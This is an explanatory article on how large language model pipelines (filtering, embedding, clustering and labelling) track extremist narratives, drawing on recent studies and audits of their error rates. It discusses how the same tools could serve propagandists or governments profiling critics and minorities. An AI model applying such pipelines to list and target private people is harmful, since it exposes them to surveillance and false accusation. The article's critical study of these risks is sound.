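# Using Large Language Models to Track Extremist Narratives: Misuse, Dual Use and Safeguards

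## What is narrative tracking, and why is it a dual-use problem?

Narrative tracking means finding recurring storylines in large collections of text and following how they spread and change. Academics, civil society groups, technology companies and security services use it on extremist narratives, which cast a group as an enemy and justify hostility or violence against it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the reading. With them, a small team can sort more than a million posts into a few dozen storylines and see which accounts push them. This helps people who want to warn a threatened community or shut down a violent network, but it could also help a propagandist choose a message or a government ministry find its critics.

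### Topics, claims and narratives

*Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) explains what a narrative is with the example of a tax cut. The tax cut is the topic, and "A new government bill proposes a tax cut" is a claim that anyone can check. Supporters build a narrative on that claim in which the cut puts money back in people's pockets and everybody gains, while opponents build one in which it is a giveaway to the rich at the expense of public services. A search for "tax cut" returns both narratives without distinguishing between them.

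Narratives tie many claims together into a view of the world. They work through emotion and identity more than accuracy, according to *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026), so correcting a single claim tends to do little to weaken them. The claims may even be true. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) searched German political posts for the kinds of storylines that foreign influence campaigns use. The largest group they found, with 15,379 posts, shared the storyline that the government deliberately endangers German children by letting in violent migrants and then covers up the crimes. A post about one such crime could be accurate, but the narrative adds the intent, the cover-up and the enemy.

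### The dispute over "extremism"

Academics and policymakers have no agreed definition of extremism, as Berger notes in the doctoral thesis *The Social Construction of Extremism* (2024). Most definitions measure extremism by distance from the mainstream, so a movement that seizes power stops counting as extremist even if its beliefs stay the same.

Berger instead defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Such action can range from verbal attacks to genocide, and violent extremism is the belief that it must be violent. Under this definition, demanding the arrest or deportation of everyone who follows a religion is extremist, but disapproving of the religion because of its tenets is not. States can be extremist too, and Berger's examples include the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the United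 States.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024), by contrast, covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn the country's parliamentary democracy, or to create a permissive environment for either. The guidance exempts lawful protest and merely holding a belief, but it protects a political system as well as people, and it lets the government decide who threatens that system. The legal scholar Clive Walker counted five definitions in use in the UK and found their boundaries uncertain. He recalls in *Extremism and the UK Policy Spiral* (2024) that one British counter-terrorism police unit designated the environmental group Extinction Rebellion as extreme in 2020, and that Russia lists LGBTQ+ groups as extremists.

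The argument over what counts as extremism continues. In November 2026, Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* described an internal British document that reportedly lists concern about immigration as a sign of "Christian extremism". By contrast, in The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism*, Berger applied the in-group and out-group definition to a US government agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

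Anyone building a tracking tool has to write a definition of extremism into its instructions or labels. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), a study of language on a white supremacist forum and a misogynist one, defines extremism narrowly as ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. A ministry could write in a much wider definition, and the same software would then search for whatever fits it.

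### From word lists to language models

Analysts have long had two ways of finding extremist material in bulk. They can use software to pull out every post that contains a word from a keyword list, or they can have people read the posts and assign each one to a category, which is called hand coding.

Keyword lists miss some extremist speech because extremists talk in code. On Incels, the misogynist forum that de Kock and colleagues studied, "roping" means suicide and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Users also coin words constantly, so a year-old list will miss the newest ones. Experts confirmed 1,401 in-group terms from the forum, and 570 of them contained one of seven stock fragments, such as "cel" or "maxx". Extremists also use dogwhistles, which are ordinary words given coded meanings, and a list that includes them flags everyone who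 uses those words innocently.

Human experts can handle coded language, but they are slow and cost money. De Kock and colleagues paid doctoral researchers $37 an hour to judge 3,050 candidate words for each forum. This covered only the vocabulary, not the 19.4 million posts on the two forums.

A large language model is a program that learns the patterns of language from vast amounts of text and can then write and follow written instructions. To track a narrative, an analyst can describe a storyline in a sentence or two and have the model sort posts by it, without labelled examples. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tested this on diplomats' tweets and on news articles. Models did better with descriptions written by people than with titles alone or descriptions written by other models. Combining several runs by majority vote improved the results further, enough that they could rival those of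 systems trained on labelled data.

The analyst doesn't need to know the storylines in advance either. Software can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then cluster nearby texts without preset categories. Schneider and colleagues used a language model to filter ordinary political criticism out of 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, clustered the remaining posts, and had a second model write a one-sentence storyline for each cluster. They ended up with 41 clusters. Some researchers call such a summary a "superclaim", which *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) describes as a short statement of the core message of a group of related texts.

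The team ran all of this on open-weight models, which anyone can run after downloading their parameters (the numbers that training produces), so no AI company had to approve the project or know about it. The filtering model needed two high-end Nvidia chips, which cloud companies rent out by the hour.

The method is not specific to extremism. Semoglou, Tselentis and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *CART*, applied a similar sequence of steps to speeches in the Greek parliament about the 2023 Tempi train crash, which killed 57 people. They sorted 4,537 statements into ten families of narrative about who was to blame and what had gone wrong. Their work is harmless and uses a public record, but someone else could do the same with the posts of a protest movement or a religious minority.

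Coded language is one source of the models' mistakes. In de Kock and colleagues' tests, one widely used model misread "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but current ones are much stronger in general.

### One page, many readers

Dual use is the property of a tool or finding that serves both a protective and a harmful purpose. An imagined report on a single cluster, with a label in the style of those that Schneider and colleagues published, makes it easier to see how this works here:

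> The storyline is that the council is hiding crimes by asylum seekers to drive local families out. It appeared in 4,200 posts from 900 accounts in six weeks, and volume doubled after a stabbing on 3 March. The most forwarded wording was "They knew and they said nothing." Five channels posted the storyline first. Sample posts and a full list of accounts are attached.

An academic would compare the page with earlier months and publish an account of how the storyline grew. A civil society group might warn the asylum hostel mentioned in the posts and help the council answer the rumour. One such group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, says it combines detection and analysis with practical work against extremism (ISD, 2024). An investigator at a social media platform would check whether a few people run many of the 900 accounts, and remove the ones that break the rules. Platforms also share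 information through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members are technology companies. In 2025 it held monthly meetings at which members' investigators discussed threats and methods (GIFCT, 2025).

Police officers would look for threats against the hostel, and then for the people around whoever made them. Intelligence services already use machine learning to rank suspects and analyse the connections between them, according to earlier research that the political scientist Stéphane Baele cites in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on what he calls "AI extremism".

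A propagandist could use the same page as audience research. It shows which wording people forward most, which event made them receptive and which channels are worth approaching. With a new report every week, the propagandist could drop slogans that few people share and refine those that spread.

Now suppose the page goes to an official whose minister is tired of criticism over asylum policy. The 900 accounts probably include both people who called for arson and people who only complained that the council had told them nothing. Because the page comes from a tool for tracking extremist narratives, the official has a reason to open a file on all of them. A government with different politics could run the same search on people who campaign for asylum seekers. Either government would be treating dissent as extremism, using software it may have bought for a legitimate purpose.

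People can be harmed even if no propagandist or government sets out to misuse the page. Anyone who obtains the list of accounts can harass the people on it, and an employer or a police officer may treat a name on the list as proof of belief. Some of those people will have quoted the storyline only to argue with it, and others will hold the opinion without belonging to any campaign. The filter that Schneider and colleagues used flagged a person who had offered to vote only for a party whose programme included "remigration", a far-right slogan for the mass removal of migrants. The human reviewer classed this as a private political view.

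### Where this departs from the usual debate

Most writing about AI and extremism focuses on dangers other than narrative tracking, chiefly AI-generated propaganda and AI-assisted attack planning. The GIFCT working group on AI put attack planning first in its survey of threats, followed by generated content and chatbots that radicalise their users. It included extremists' "network and audience analyses" under recruitment, which it considered less prevalent. The European Commission's summary of Hedayah's *Artificial Intelligence for Counter Extremism* (2025), a review of 52 publications, lists deepfakes, content adapted into many languages, and disinformation. Baele lists thirteen ways extremists could use generative AI, from blackmail to advice on violence, but does not include studying what an audience already believes and repeats.

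A company can try to stop its model from producing a recruitment poster or bomb-making instructions because these are harmful in themselves. A cluster report, however, is the same document whoever asked for it, and the harm depends on what the reader does with it. Narrative tracking also has more possible misusers, including the states and companies that most proposals about AI-generated propaganda rely on for protection.

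Alistair Millar, president of the non-governmental Fourth Freedom Forum, calls AI a "profound dual-use challenge" for the prevention of violent extremism. In *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, Millar (2026) warns that a government can use profiling systems meant to find vulnerable people to target political dissent and minority communities, because governments have repeatedly put counter-terrorism powers to new purposes once political conditions changed. Millar also says that extremists can use commercial data analytics to pick out isolated and frustrated people, but supports this less well, since the example offered is Islamic State recruiters in the early 2010s, who did it by hand.

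Baele sorts the wider debate into two deliberately exaggerated positions. The alarming diagnosis is that AI gives extremists the advantage, because they can produce more content in more languages at lower cost, and can get around safeguards faster than democracies can legislate. The reassuring one is that regulation will catch up, that companies have commercial reasons to keep harmful content out of their products, and that AI will improve the detection of extremist material. On this view, many extremists will also avoid the technology, because a cleric or ideologue who publishes machine-written text risks looking inauthentic.

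That last argument is reasonable for generated propaganda but much weaker for narrative tracking. A preacher's followers never see the software that showed which sermon people shared most, so using it doesn't reduce the preacher's authority.

Baele thinks both diagnoses tell the same oversimplified story of an AI revolution, and proposes a third, in which AI strengthens both extremists and strong states. Extremists adopt a new technology, the state criminalises some uses of it and expands its own surveillance, extremists adapt, and the cycle repeats. The evidence for this cycle is mostly historical, drawn from firearms, smuggling and the "war on terror", with only a few early signs from AI itself. The reassuring diagnosis counts better detection software as a gain, but in Baele's account it also increases state power, and that increase may outlast the threat that justified it.

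## How does a language model turn posts into a map of narratives?

A language model is one part of a narrative-tracking pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which each step works on the output of the last. The other steps are mostly geometry and counting. The pipeline that Schneider and colleagues built for German political posts is a good example because they published their settings for each step. They adapted it from BERTopic, a popular program for sorting texts by topic. Some steps reveal much more than others about the people who wrote the posts.

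### Collecting and filtering the posts

The team gathered posts from the weeks before the German federal election of February 2025. On X, they searched for the name of every politician in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and got 829,191 posts. More than a quarter were about Alice Weidel, a leader of the right-wing party AfD. On Reddit, they searched for parties, politicians and popular political channels and got 362,753 posts. The largest Reddit sources leaned left. On Telegram, where researchers have to join specific groups to read their messages, the team joined 219 groups, mostly right-wing conspiracy groups, and collected 63,951 messages.

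These choices affect every later step. A large cluster shows that a storyline was common in this collection, but it may be much rarer in Germany as a whole. Even before a model processes the posts, anyone who keeps the account names can see who writes about which politician and who posts in which Telegram group.

Next, the team used a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, to decide whether to keep each post. They instructed it to act as a threat analyst and look for attempts to "collapse uncertainty" into a malicious plot. A post also had to match a motif from at least one documented influence campaign, such as Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that cloned the websites of real newspapers. The model was instructed to answer "false" for ordinary criticism of the government, doubts about a policy and complaints about personal finances. To develop these instructions,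 human experts supplied storylines and examples, and Google's Gemini turned them into a structured prompt. The team repeated this cycle until the prompt worked well enough.

The model could also use knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. It flagged a post because it recognised the web address rtde.media as a stand-in for the Russian state broadcaster RT. But this means an analyst can't tell from the prompt alone what the model will treat as manipulation.

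For each post, the filter returned a true-or-false verdict and a short written reason. It kept about a tenth of the collection, by the team's rough estimate. The verdict is crude, since it shows only that a post resembles a known campaign, but it is quite sensitive information about the person who posted it. The written reason describes the supposed motive behind a single post, so storing it next to an account name amounts to accusing that person. In the team's own audit, about a third of the flagged posts were errors.

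### Turning meaning into distance

A second model converted each remaining post into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors, so larger numbers alone don't raise the similarity. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

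Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers. "The town hall buried another crime" might be (0.8, 0.6), "Why did the papers hide this stabbing?" might be (0.6, 0.8), and "Our taxes pay for their war" might be (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the denominator of the similarity formula is 1. The first two posts have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, although they share almost no words. The first and third have a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

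An ordinary embedding tends to place texts by subject, so an accusation about a stabbing could land next to a police report on the same stabbing. Schneider and colleagues chose an embedding model that accepts an instruction, and told it to identify the "strategic narrative, manipulative intent, and underlying disinformation motive" of each post. They hoped that two accusations of a cover-up would then land together even if they concerned different crimes. They published no comparison with an uninstructed embedding, so it's hard to say how much the instruction helped. *From Repetition to Recognition* gives some reason for doubt, noting from earlier research that embedding models capture the surface meaning of a text more reliably than what it implies.

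The embeddings let an analyst search posts by meaning, although nobody can read a political opinion directly from a list of 4,096 numbers. The analyst can start from one post and retrieve the thousand most similar ones, whatever words they use, along with the accounts that posted them. The analyst could also place people on the same map as posts by averaging the embeddings of everything each account has posted.

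Clustering in 4,096 dimensions is slow, so the team used a method called UMAP to reduce each embedding to five numbers. UMAP is designed to keep each post close to its nearest neighbours, here the nearest 15, and gives less weight to long distances. The team also made a version with two numbers per post to draw the map on a page.

Reducing the number of values that represent each post loses some of its nearest neighbours. Semoglou and colleagues used the same embedding model on Greek parliamentary speeches and reduced the results with an older method, principal component analysis. They preserved 81% of the original nearest neighbours with 200 numbers per paragraph, but only 34% with 25. UMAP may well do better because it is designed to preserve neighbours, but the German team didn't report checking this for its reduction to five numbers. Reduction adds no information about anyone, though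 it can place a person's post next to posts that it doesn't much resemble.

### Finding the crowded places

The team then ran HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds regions where points lie close together. The analyst doesn't have to set the number of clusters, and posts outside these regions are labelled noise. The algorithm uses no information about language, so it also works on other kinds of data. *Fast conformational clustering of extensive molecular dynamics simulation data* applies it to the shapes of molecules.

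HDBSCAN starts by changing the distances. Each point has a core distance, which is how far it is to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, so points in crowded regions have small core distances and isolated points have large ones. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) gives the formula for the new distance between two points *p* and *q*, called the mutual reachability distance:

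$$d_{\text{mreach}}(p,q)=\max\{d_{\text{core}}(p),\ d_{\text{core}}(q),\ d(p,q)\}$$

Here *d(p,q)* is the distance before the change. An invented example shows the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, eight posts lie along a single line, *k* is 2, and a cluster needs at least three posts.

| Post | Text | Position | Core distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They knew about the attacks and kept quiet | 0 | 2 |
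| B | The town hall buried another crime | 1 | 1 |
| C | Why did the papers hide this stabbing? | 2 | 2 |
| D | Our taxes pay for their war | 10 | 2 |
| E | The arms lobby wants this war | 11 | 1 |
| F | Peace would ruin their profits | 12 | 2 |
| G | That clinic is testing jabs on us | 21 | 9 |
| H | Keep your kids away from the clinic | 22 | 10 |

B and C are 1 apart, and so are G and H. But B and C have other points nearby, so their mutual reachability distance is only 2. For G and H it is 10, because they are far from any other point.

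The algorithm then connects all eight posts with the shortest possible set of links and cuts the links one by one, longest first. Cutting the link of length 10 detaches H, and cutting the link of length 9 detaches G. A cluster needs at least three posts, so both become noise. Cutting the link of length 8 separates A, B and C from D, E and F. Each group has three posts, so HDBSCAN accepts both as clusters. With thousands of posts, the groups keep splitting, and the algorithm selects those that persist over a wide range of distances, as *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) explains.

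G and H share a storyline about the clinic, as A, B and C share one about the town hall, but they drop out because only two people posted it. Schneider and colleagues see the noise category as a safeguard that catches posts their filter flagged by mistake, and it probably does catch unusual ones. But HDBSCAN measures how crowded a region is, and posts expressing a private opinion that thousands of people hold will be just as crowded as posts from a campaign.

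The minimum cluster size therefore matters a great deal. The team tried six values on the same posts:

| Minimum posts per cluster | Clusters | Posts left as noise | Average distance between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118 | 43.8% | 0.323 |
| 200 | 75 | 40.0% | 0.315 |
| 400 | 41 | 29.7% | 0.306 |
| 600 | 32 | 30.2% | 0.305 |
| 800 | 29 | 31.2% | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 32.2% | 0.286 |

They chose 400, where the noise was lowest. This was a compromise, because 100 scored best on the measure in the last column, the average cosine distance between the finished labels. A lower minimum leaves more posts out, probably because it lets the algorithm split a broad group into several small, tight ones and discard the posts in between. A very high minimum probably leaves posts out by discarding whole groups. The headline result of 41 narratives depends partly on this setting. A minimum of 100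 would have produced almost three times as many from the same material.

Clustering gives each post a group number, which shows which posts resemble each other and how large each group is. It shows nothing about people until someone adds the account names, which turns the results into a list of who has repeated which storyline. The German team published the number of posts but not the number of accounts that wrote them. A cluster of 400 posts could come from 400 people or from a handful who post often.

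### Writing the labels

In the last step, a larger version of Qwen3.5 received the posts in each cluster and the words that distinguished that cluster from the others. The prompt specified a one-sentence label containing the core claim, the enemy and the manipulative angle. The label for the second-largest cluster, with 10,450 posts, described the claim that German and Western elites sacrifice peace to a proxy war with Russia so that lobbyists can profit. The label for the third-largest, with 9,354 posts, described the claim that health authorities sell out the population to drug companies by forcing dangerous vaccines on it.

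The researchers sorted many of the labels by hand into four themes: that migrants are deliberately replacing the native population, that Germany is fighting a proxy war for the United States, that climate policy is a cover for dictatorship, and that the AfD is the nation's only saviour.

When a prompt asks for an enemy and an angle, the model will tend to supply them, even for a cluster of ordinary complaints. The team's summary of the prompt gives "deliberate betrayal" as an example of an angle, and the labels of two of the five largest clusters begin with those words. Some of the similarity among the labels may therefore come from the prompt.

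The people named in the labels are public figures, such as the politicians Nancy Faeser and Robert Habeck and the businessman Elon Musk. Ordinary users aren't named, but a label written for the whole group is applied to each of them. The label of the fifth-largest cluster, with 3,266 posts, combines claims about complicity in an Israeli genocide, the replacement of white people and a Jewish conspiracy that controls Western governments. Someone who posted only the first of these claims could easily end up in the cluster, and the label would then attribute the other two to them as well.

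### Other ways to build the map

The German pipeline embeds whole posts, which is awkward when a post makes several claims. Some other designs extract the claims first. *DiNaM* (Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 10,493 articles by European fact-checkers. A language model picks out the articles that review only false claims, extracts those claims, checks each one against the article and tries again if the check fails. The software then clusters the claims, and a model summarises each cluster in at most 15 words.

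The extracted claims need checking because a careless extraction can include the fact-checker's correction. For example, keeping the words "AI-generated" from "AI-generated images show Pope Francis in a white puffer coat" turns the false claim into a true one. About 8% of the claims needed a second attempt, and fewer than 1% were still wrong after it. DiNaM's narratives scored 16% to 25% higher than those from general-purpose methods on the team's measure of similarity to a set written by experts.

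The design is of limited use for work on extremism because it finds only narratives made of demonstrably false claims, and extremist narratives often rest on true ones. But it exposes very few people. It uses published articles, so the map shows which falsehoods circulate without listing the accounts that posted them.

A much simpler design uses no large language model. Software that parses grammar reduces each sentence to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "council – hides – crimes", and then clusters these triples. The triple nearest the middle of each cluster becomes its label. This method takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but triples capture little irony or implied meaning.

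Other researchers replace clusters with networks of ideas. In one design, a language model extracts short statements from each text, along with the people and things they mention and the relationships between them. An algorithm then searches the network for communities, parts with many links inside and few to the outside. A model writes a label for each one. Two statements can end up in the same community because they involve the same actors, even if their wording is very different.

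*Modeling Narrative Archetypes in Conspiratorial Narratives* (Shimgekar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked the messages themselves, using 553,648 from six Telegram groups in Singapore. The team first trained a classifier to mark each message as conspiratorial or not. A link between two messages was positive if their marks matched and negative if they differed, and its strength depended on how similar the texts were. The seven resulting clusters have names such as "Medical Concerns" and "Banking and Finance", which sound more like topics than narratives. One Telegram group also supplied about 95% of the messages, so the map mostly describes that group. Still, the team found that conspiratorial messages appeared within everyday talk about money and legal matters, so a tool that marks whole groups as conspiratorial would wrongly include many people who were there for the everyday talk.

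Semoglou and colleagues rely more on human interpretation for the final step. They started with 117,716 paragraphs of parliamentary speech and grouped them by subject with k-means, an algorithm that sorts every text into one of a preset number of clusters. They kept the five clusters that seemed related to the Tempi train crash. A language model then read each of the 10,229 paragraphs in these clusters. It marked more than half as irrelevant and wrote a one-sentence statement of the narrative in each of the others. Five annotators compared statements with the original paragraphs and picked the model's version as the best fit 84.6% of the time.

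The team clustered the statements into ten groups and interpreted each group from its most typical statements and distinguishing words. The groups overlap considerably. The final grouping scored about 0.20 on a scale where 1 means the clusters are well separated and 0 means texts sit on the borders between them. For example, the finished taxonomy lists a government cover-up and government obstruction of the investigation as separate families, but another analyst might have merged them.

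This project's data revealed the most about individuals because each paragraph came with the speaker's name, gender and party. That is appropriate for members of parliament speaking on the record. But the model's input also included the speaker's party, so the statements it wrote may have depended partly on who was speaking. Including such personal details would be much riskier if the speakers were private citizens.

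### What a direct comparison found

In September 2026, *From Repetition to Recognition* compared several of these designs on seven datasets, ranging from social media adverts against climate policy to German Telegram messages about COVID-19. The researchers tested the grammar-based triples, a version of DiNaM's claim clustering, and the network of statements. They also had a language model extract claims in four roles, including journalist and fact-checker, and then either clustered the claims or built a network from them.

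No method was clearly best on the automated scores. Clustering did better than networks in 13 of 14 comparisons when the researchers measured the average distance between the generated labels and the experts' labels. Networks did better in 12 of 14 when the researchers paired each generated label with a different expert label. The triples sometimes outscored designs that used a language model, which the researchers took as a sign that the scores are limited.

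People who looked at the labels found a more serious difference. One dataset contained news articles in five languages on two main topics, the war in Ukraine and climate change. With the minimum cluster size at 25, DiNaM's usual setting, claim clustering produced 141 labels, of which 83% were about Ukraine and 2% about climate. Most of the climate material had gone into the noise category. Lowering the minimum to 15 raised climate's share of the labels to 34%, but lowering it to 2 produced 4,069 labels, too many to check. On its default setting, the network design produced labels that were 38% about Ukraine and 29% about climate, and both topics still appeared on every setting the researchers tried.

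None of the automated scores revealed the problem. This is a worry for anyone tracking extremism, because a small, new movement is the kind of minority topic that a high minimum would hide. However, the finding comes from one dataset, and the problem would not appear in a collection about a single subject.

Networks can also pick up a narrative that occurs only once, although Sosnowski's team defines a narrative as something that emerges from repeated claims. In the two datasets that people checked by hand, 30% and 38% of the network labels came from a single claim, and the two annotators accepted many of these as recognisable disinformation narratives. They hadn't been told how often each one occurred, so they may have recognised them from elsewhere. Both annotators also co-wrote the study, so their judgement is weaker evidence than outsiders' would be. They accepted more of the labels from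 clustering (62% and 60%) than from networks (55% and 47%), so the network design seems to find more rare narratives but also to produce more useless labels.

The choice also affects privacy. A label based on one claim can be traced to a single text and its author more easily than a label that summarises 400 posts, which usually describes many people.

### Adding the network

All of these designs can show what people say, but showing which accounts or channels are connected also requires network mapping. *Tracing the 2024 U.S. election debate on Telegram with LLMs* (Paoletti, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) combined network mapping with analysis of what people said, using 486 million messages from almost 29,000 Telegram chats (discussion groups and broadcast channels).

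A forwarded Telegram message keeps the identifier of its original source. The team began by linking any two chats that had forwarded something from the same source, and made the link stronger for each further source the chats had in common. An algorithm then found eight communities among the 21,293 chats that formed one connected network. Because the algorithm used only these links and not the text of the messages, the method also works for chats that contain only pictures or use a language the topic software can't handle.

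The topics came from a sample of English messages sent in July 2024, the month of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Although other researchers had assembled the collection by searching for election terms, 82% of that month's English messages were about cryptocurrency, and many of these were spam. The topics matched the forwarding communities well. In each of the five communities with mostly English chats, more than 80% of those chats shared the same general subject, either politics or cryptocurrency.

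This let the team discard entire communities as off-topic and keep 69.6 million messages, 14.3% of the original total. The method removes spam efficiently, but it also assigns a subject to a chat based on the other chats in its community. A security service could use the same reasoning to mark a chat as extremist before anyone had read it.

A language model then wrote 115,894 summaries, one for each active chat on each day of June and July 2024. The team clustered these and merged near-duplicates, which left 36 topics. Some summaries had failed because the model refused to describe extremist content, and the clustering software had grouped such boilerplate replies into false topics. The team moved five of these, containing 2.3% of the summaries, into the noise category, and so lost some of the material that a study of extremism would need.

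The researchers next looked for chats that kept turning to the same topic on the same day. This happens by chance, especially when there is big news, so they calculated how often to expect it. If *N* chats are active on a day and *n* of them discuss topic *t*, the probability that two randomly chosen chats have the same topic is

$$p=\sum_{t}\frac{n_t(n_t-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The team added up *p* over all the days on which both chats were active to get the expected number of matches, *μ*. They kept a link if (*O* − *μ*)/√*μ* was at least 2, where *O* is the observed number of matches. For example, if two chats would have 9 matches by chance but actually have 18, the result is (18 − 9)/√9 = 3, so the link stays.

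The correction matters because many chats can take up the same subject at once without coordinating. The Telegram study found bursts of attention around ten events, including the attempt on Trump's life, when many chats discussed the same subject simply because it was in the news. The formula therefore sets a higher expected number of matches on such days. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a group of accounts on X and TikTok sharing the same complex narrative simultaneously as a strong signal of inauthentic coordination, but a tool that looks only for simultaneous posting could mistake a shared reaction to the news for coordination.

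The team used these links to find nine groups of chats, which they call thematic spheres. The largest contained 17.6% of the 4,059 chats in this network, and many of its chats discussed antisemitic themes mixed with political news. When the researchers drew a separate network from forwarded messages, about 80% of this sphere fell into a single community, so its chats tended to forward the same messages as well as discuss the same topics. They were less isolated in the outside websites they linked to, many of which were also shared in other spheres.

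Together, the two kinds of evidence make a stronger case that these chats form a community than either does alone. They don't show that every chat in the sphere is antisemitic, let alone every member. Paoletti and colleagues didn't analyse individual users or use bot detection, and they list both omissions as limitations to fix in future work.

An analyst could easily run the same calculations on accounts, since messages in Telegram groups come with their senders. Some researchers already store this information with the narratives. The Slovak research institute KInIT added the author, source channel and time of messages to a system built on BERTopic and HDBSCAN, to follow narratives over time and combine related ones into campaigns, according to its *V3.2 Vyskumna sprava o modeloch a metodach detekcie dezinformacnych kampani* (2026). Anyone with such a database can look up the people who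 posted a narrative, or every narrative that the software has attached to a person's name.

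## How often are the tools wrong, and who is wrongly flagged?

Tracking software can flag a post it should have left alone or miss one it should have caught. Researchers measure these errors with precision and recall, and both can be much higher in tests than on a real platform.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged. Recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. Suppose 10 out of 100 posts push an extremist narrative, and a filter flags 12 posts, including 8 of those 10. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%.

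A filter that flags everything has perfect recall, so neither number means much alone. Researchers often combine them into a single score, called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The filter in the example has an F1 score of 73%. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a police force, because a false positive could start an investigation.

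The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything searched. In the example it is 10%. Suppose the same filter searches 10,000 posts, of which only 10 push the narrative. It still catches 8 of them, but at its earlier error rate of 4 in every 90 innocent posts, it also wrongly flags 444 of the 9,990 innocent ones. Its precision drops from 67% to under 2% because the narrative is rarer.

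### The audit of the German filter

Schneider and colleagues checked their filter on 200 posts, half of which it had flagged. A human reviewer judged each post without seeing the model's verdict. The published scores correspond to these counts:

| | Reviewer saw a manipulative narrative | Reviewer saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged the post | 66 | 34 |
| Filter passed the post | 6 | 94 |

Precision was therefore 0.66, recall was 0.92 (66/72), and F1 was 0.77. The reviewer could set aside very ambiguous posts as borderline, and the team replaced them with clearer ones. This probably raised the scores, since the filter is most likely to misclassify ambiguous posts.

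The precision should roughly carry over to the full collection of about 1.26 million posts, because the 100 flagged posts in the audit were a random sample of everything the filter flagged. The recall doesn't carry over, because half of the audited posts were unflagged, while in the full collection unflagged posts far outnumber flagged ones. At 6 misses per 100 unflagged posts, recall would be lower in the full collection than in the audit.

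Schneider and colleagues give no recall for the full collection, but their figures allow an estimate. They suggest that the filter flags roughly a tenth of the posts. Out of 1,000 posts, it would then flag 100, 66 of them correctly, and miss 54 among the other 900. It would therefore catch 66 of the 120 posts it should have flagged, an estimated recall of 55%.

The team didn't publish the exact share of posts flagged, but the cluster sizes allow a rough estimate. The five largest clusters contain 42,165 posts, and each of the other 36 must contain between 400 and 3,266. Adding back the 29.7% of flagged posts that were classed as noise gives a total of roughly 80,000 to 227,000 flagged posts, or 6% to 18% of the collection. Recall would be about 43% at the bottom of that range and 71% at the top.

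The audit was also small. Six misses in a sample of 100 could easily come from a true rate anywhere from 2% to 13%. With a tenth of posts flagged, that uncertainty alone would put recall between 37% and 77%. The team presents the filter as accepting false alarms to avoid losing narratives, but it may well lose about half of the relevant posts, and a third of the posts it keeps are false alarms.

### Private opinions and the clustering step

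The post whose author would vote only for a party that promised "remigration" shows how a false alarm happens. The model's written explanation linked the slogan to "identity threat" and described the post as framing migration as an existential crisis to polarise voters. The reviewer thought this reading followed from the instructions, but also thought a citizen could simply believe migration was too high and use a controversial slogan to say so.

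The instructions defined manipulation as intentional, coordinated behaviour. A single post usually contains no evidence of coordination, so a more capable model reading the same post would have the same difficulty. An analyst would need other evidence, such as signs that one person runs many of the accounts.

The model's written reasons can make its errors harder to spot. In the blind round, the reviewer disagreed with 40 of the 200 verdicts. In a second round, the reviewer saw the verdicts and reasons together and agreed with the reasoning in 95.5% of cases, so they must have accepted the reasoning behind at least 31 of those 40 verdicts. An official who sees such a reason next to someone's name could easily be persuaded by it.

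Schneider and colleagues rely on the clustering step to remove false alarms as noise, but their own figures show that it can't remove them all. About 34% of flagged posts were errors, and clustering discarded only 29.7% of flagged posts. Even if every discarded post had been an error, about 6% of the posts left in the clusters would still be wrong. If clustering discarded errors and correct flags at the same rate, the error rate would stay at about 34%.

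The true figure could be anywhere in that range or above it, since the team didn't audit the posts that remained after clustering. It is probably not near the bottom of the range, because clustering keeps any opinion that enough people repeat. A cluster of "remigration" posts could come from a campaign, thousands of voters, or both.

### Coded language

Misreading slang can cause tools to flag harmless posts and miss extremist ones. De Kock and colleagues first tested whether models could identify in-group language among words from Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build many words from the same fragments. Without those words, the best Incels score fell to 71.0%.

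Giving the models full instructions, including the forum's name and ideology, raised the best scores by about 10 percentage points compared with a bare definition of in-group language. Adding real posts containing the word raised recall for most models but lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt said the posts came from the forum, which linked the word to the group. An analyst who tells a model that a message comes from a suspicious Telegram channel might get more false alarms for the same reason.

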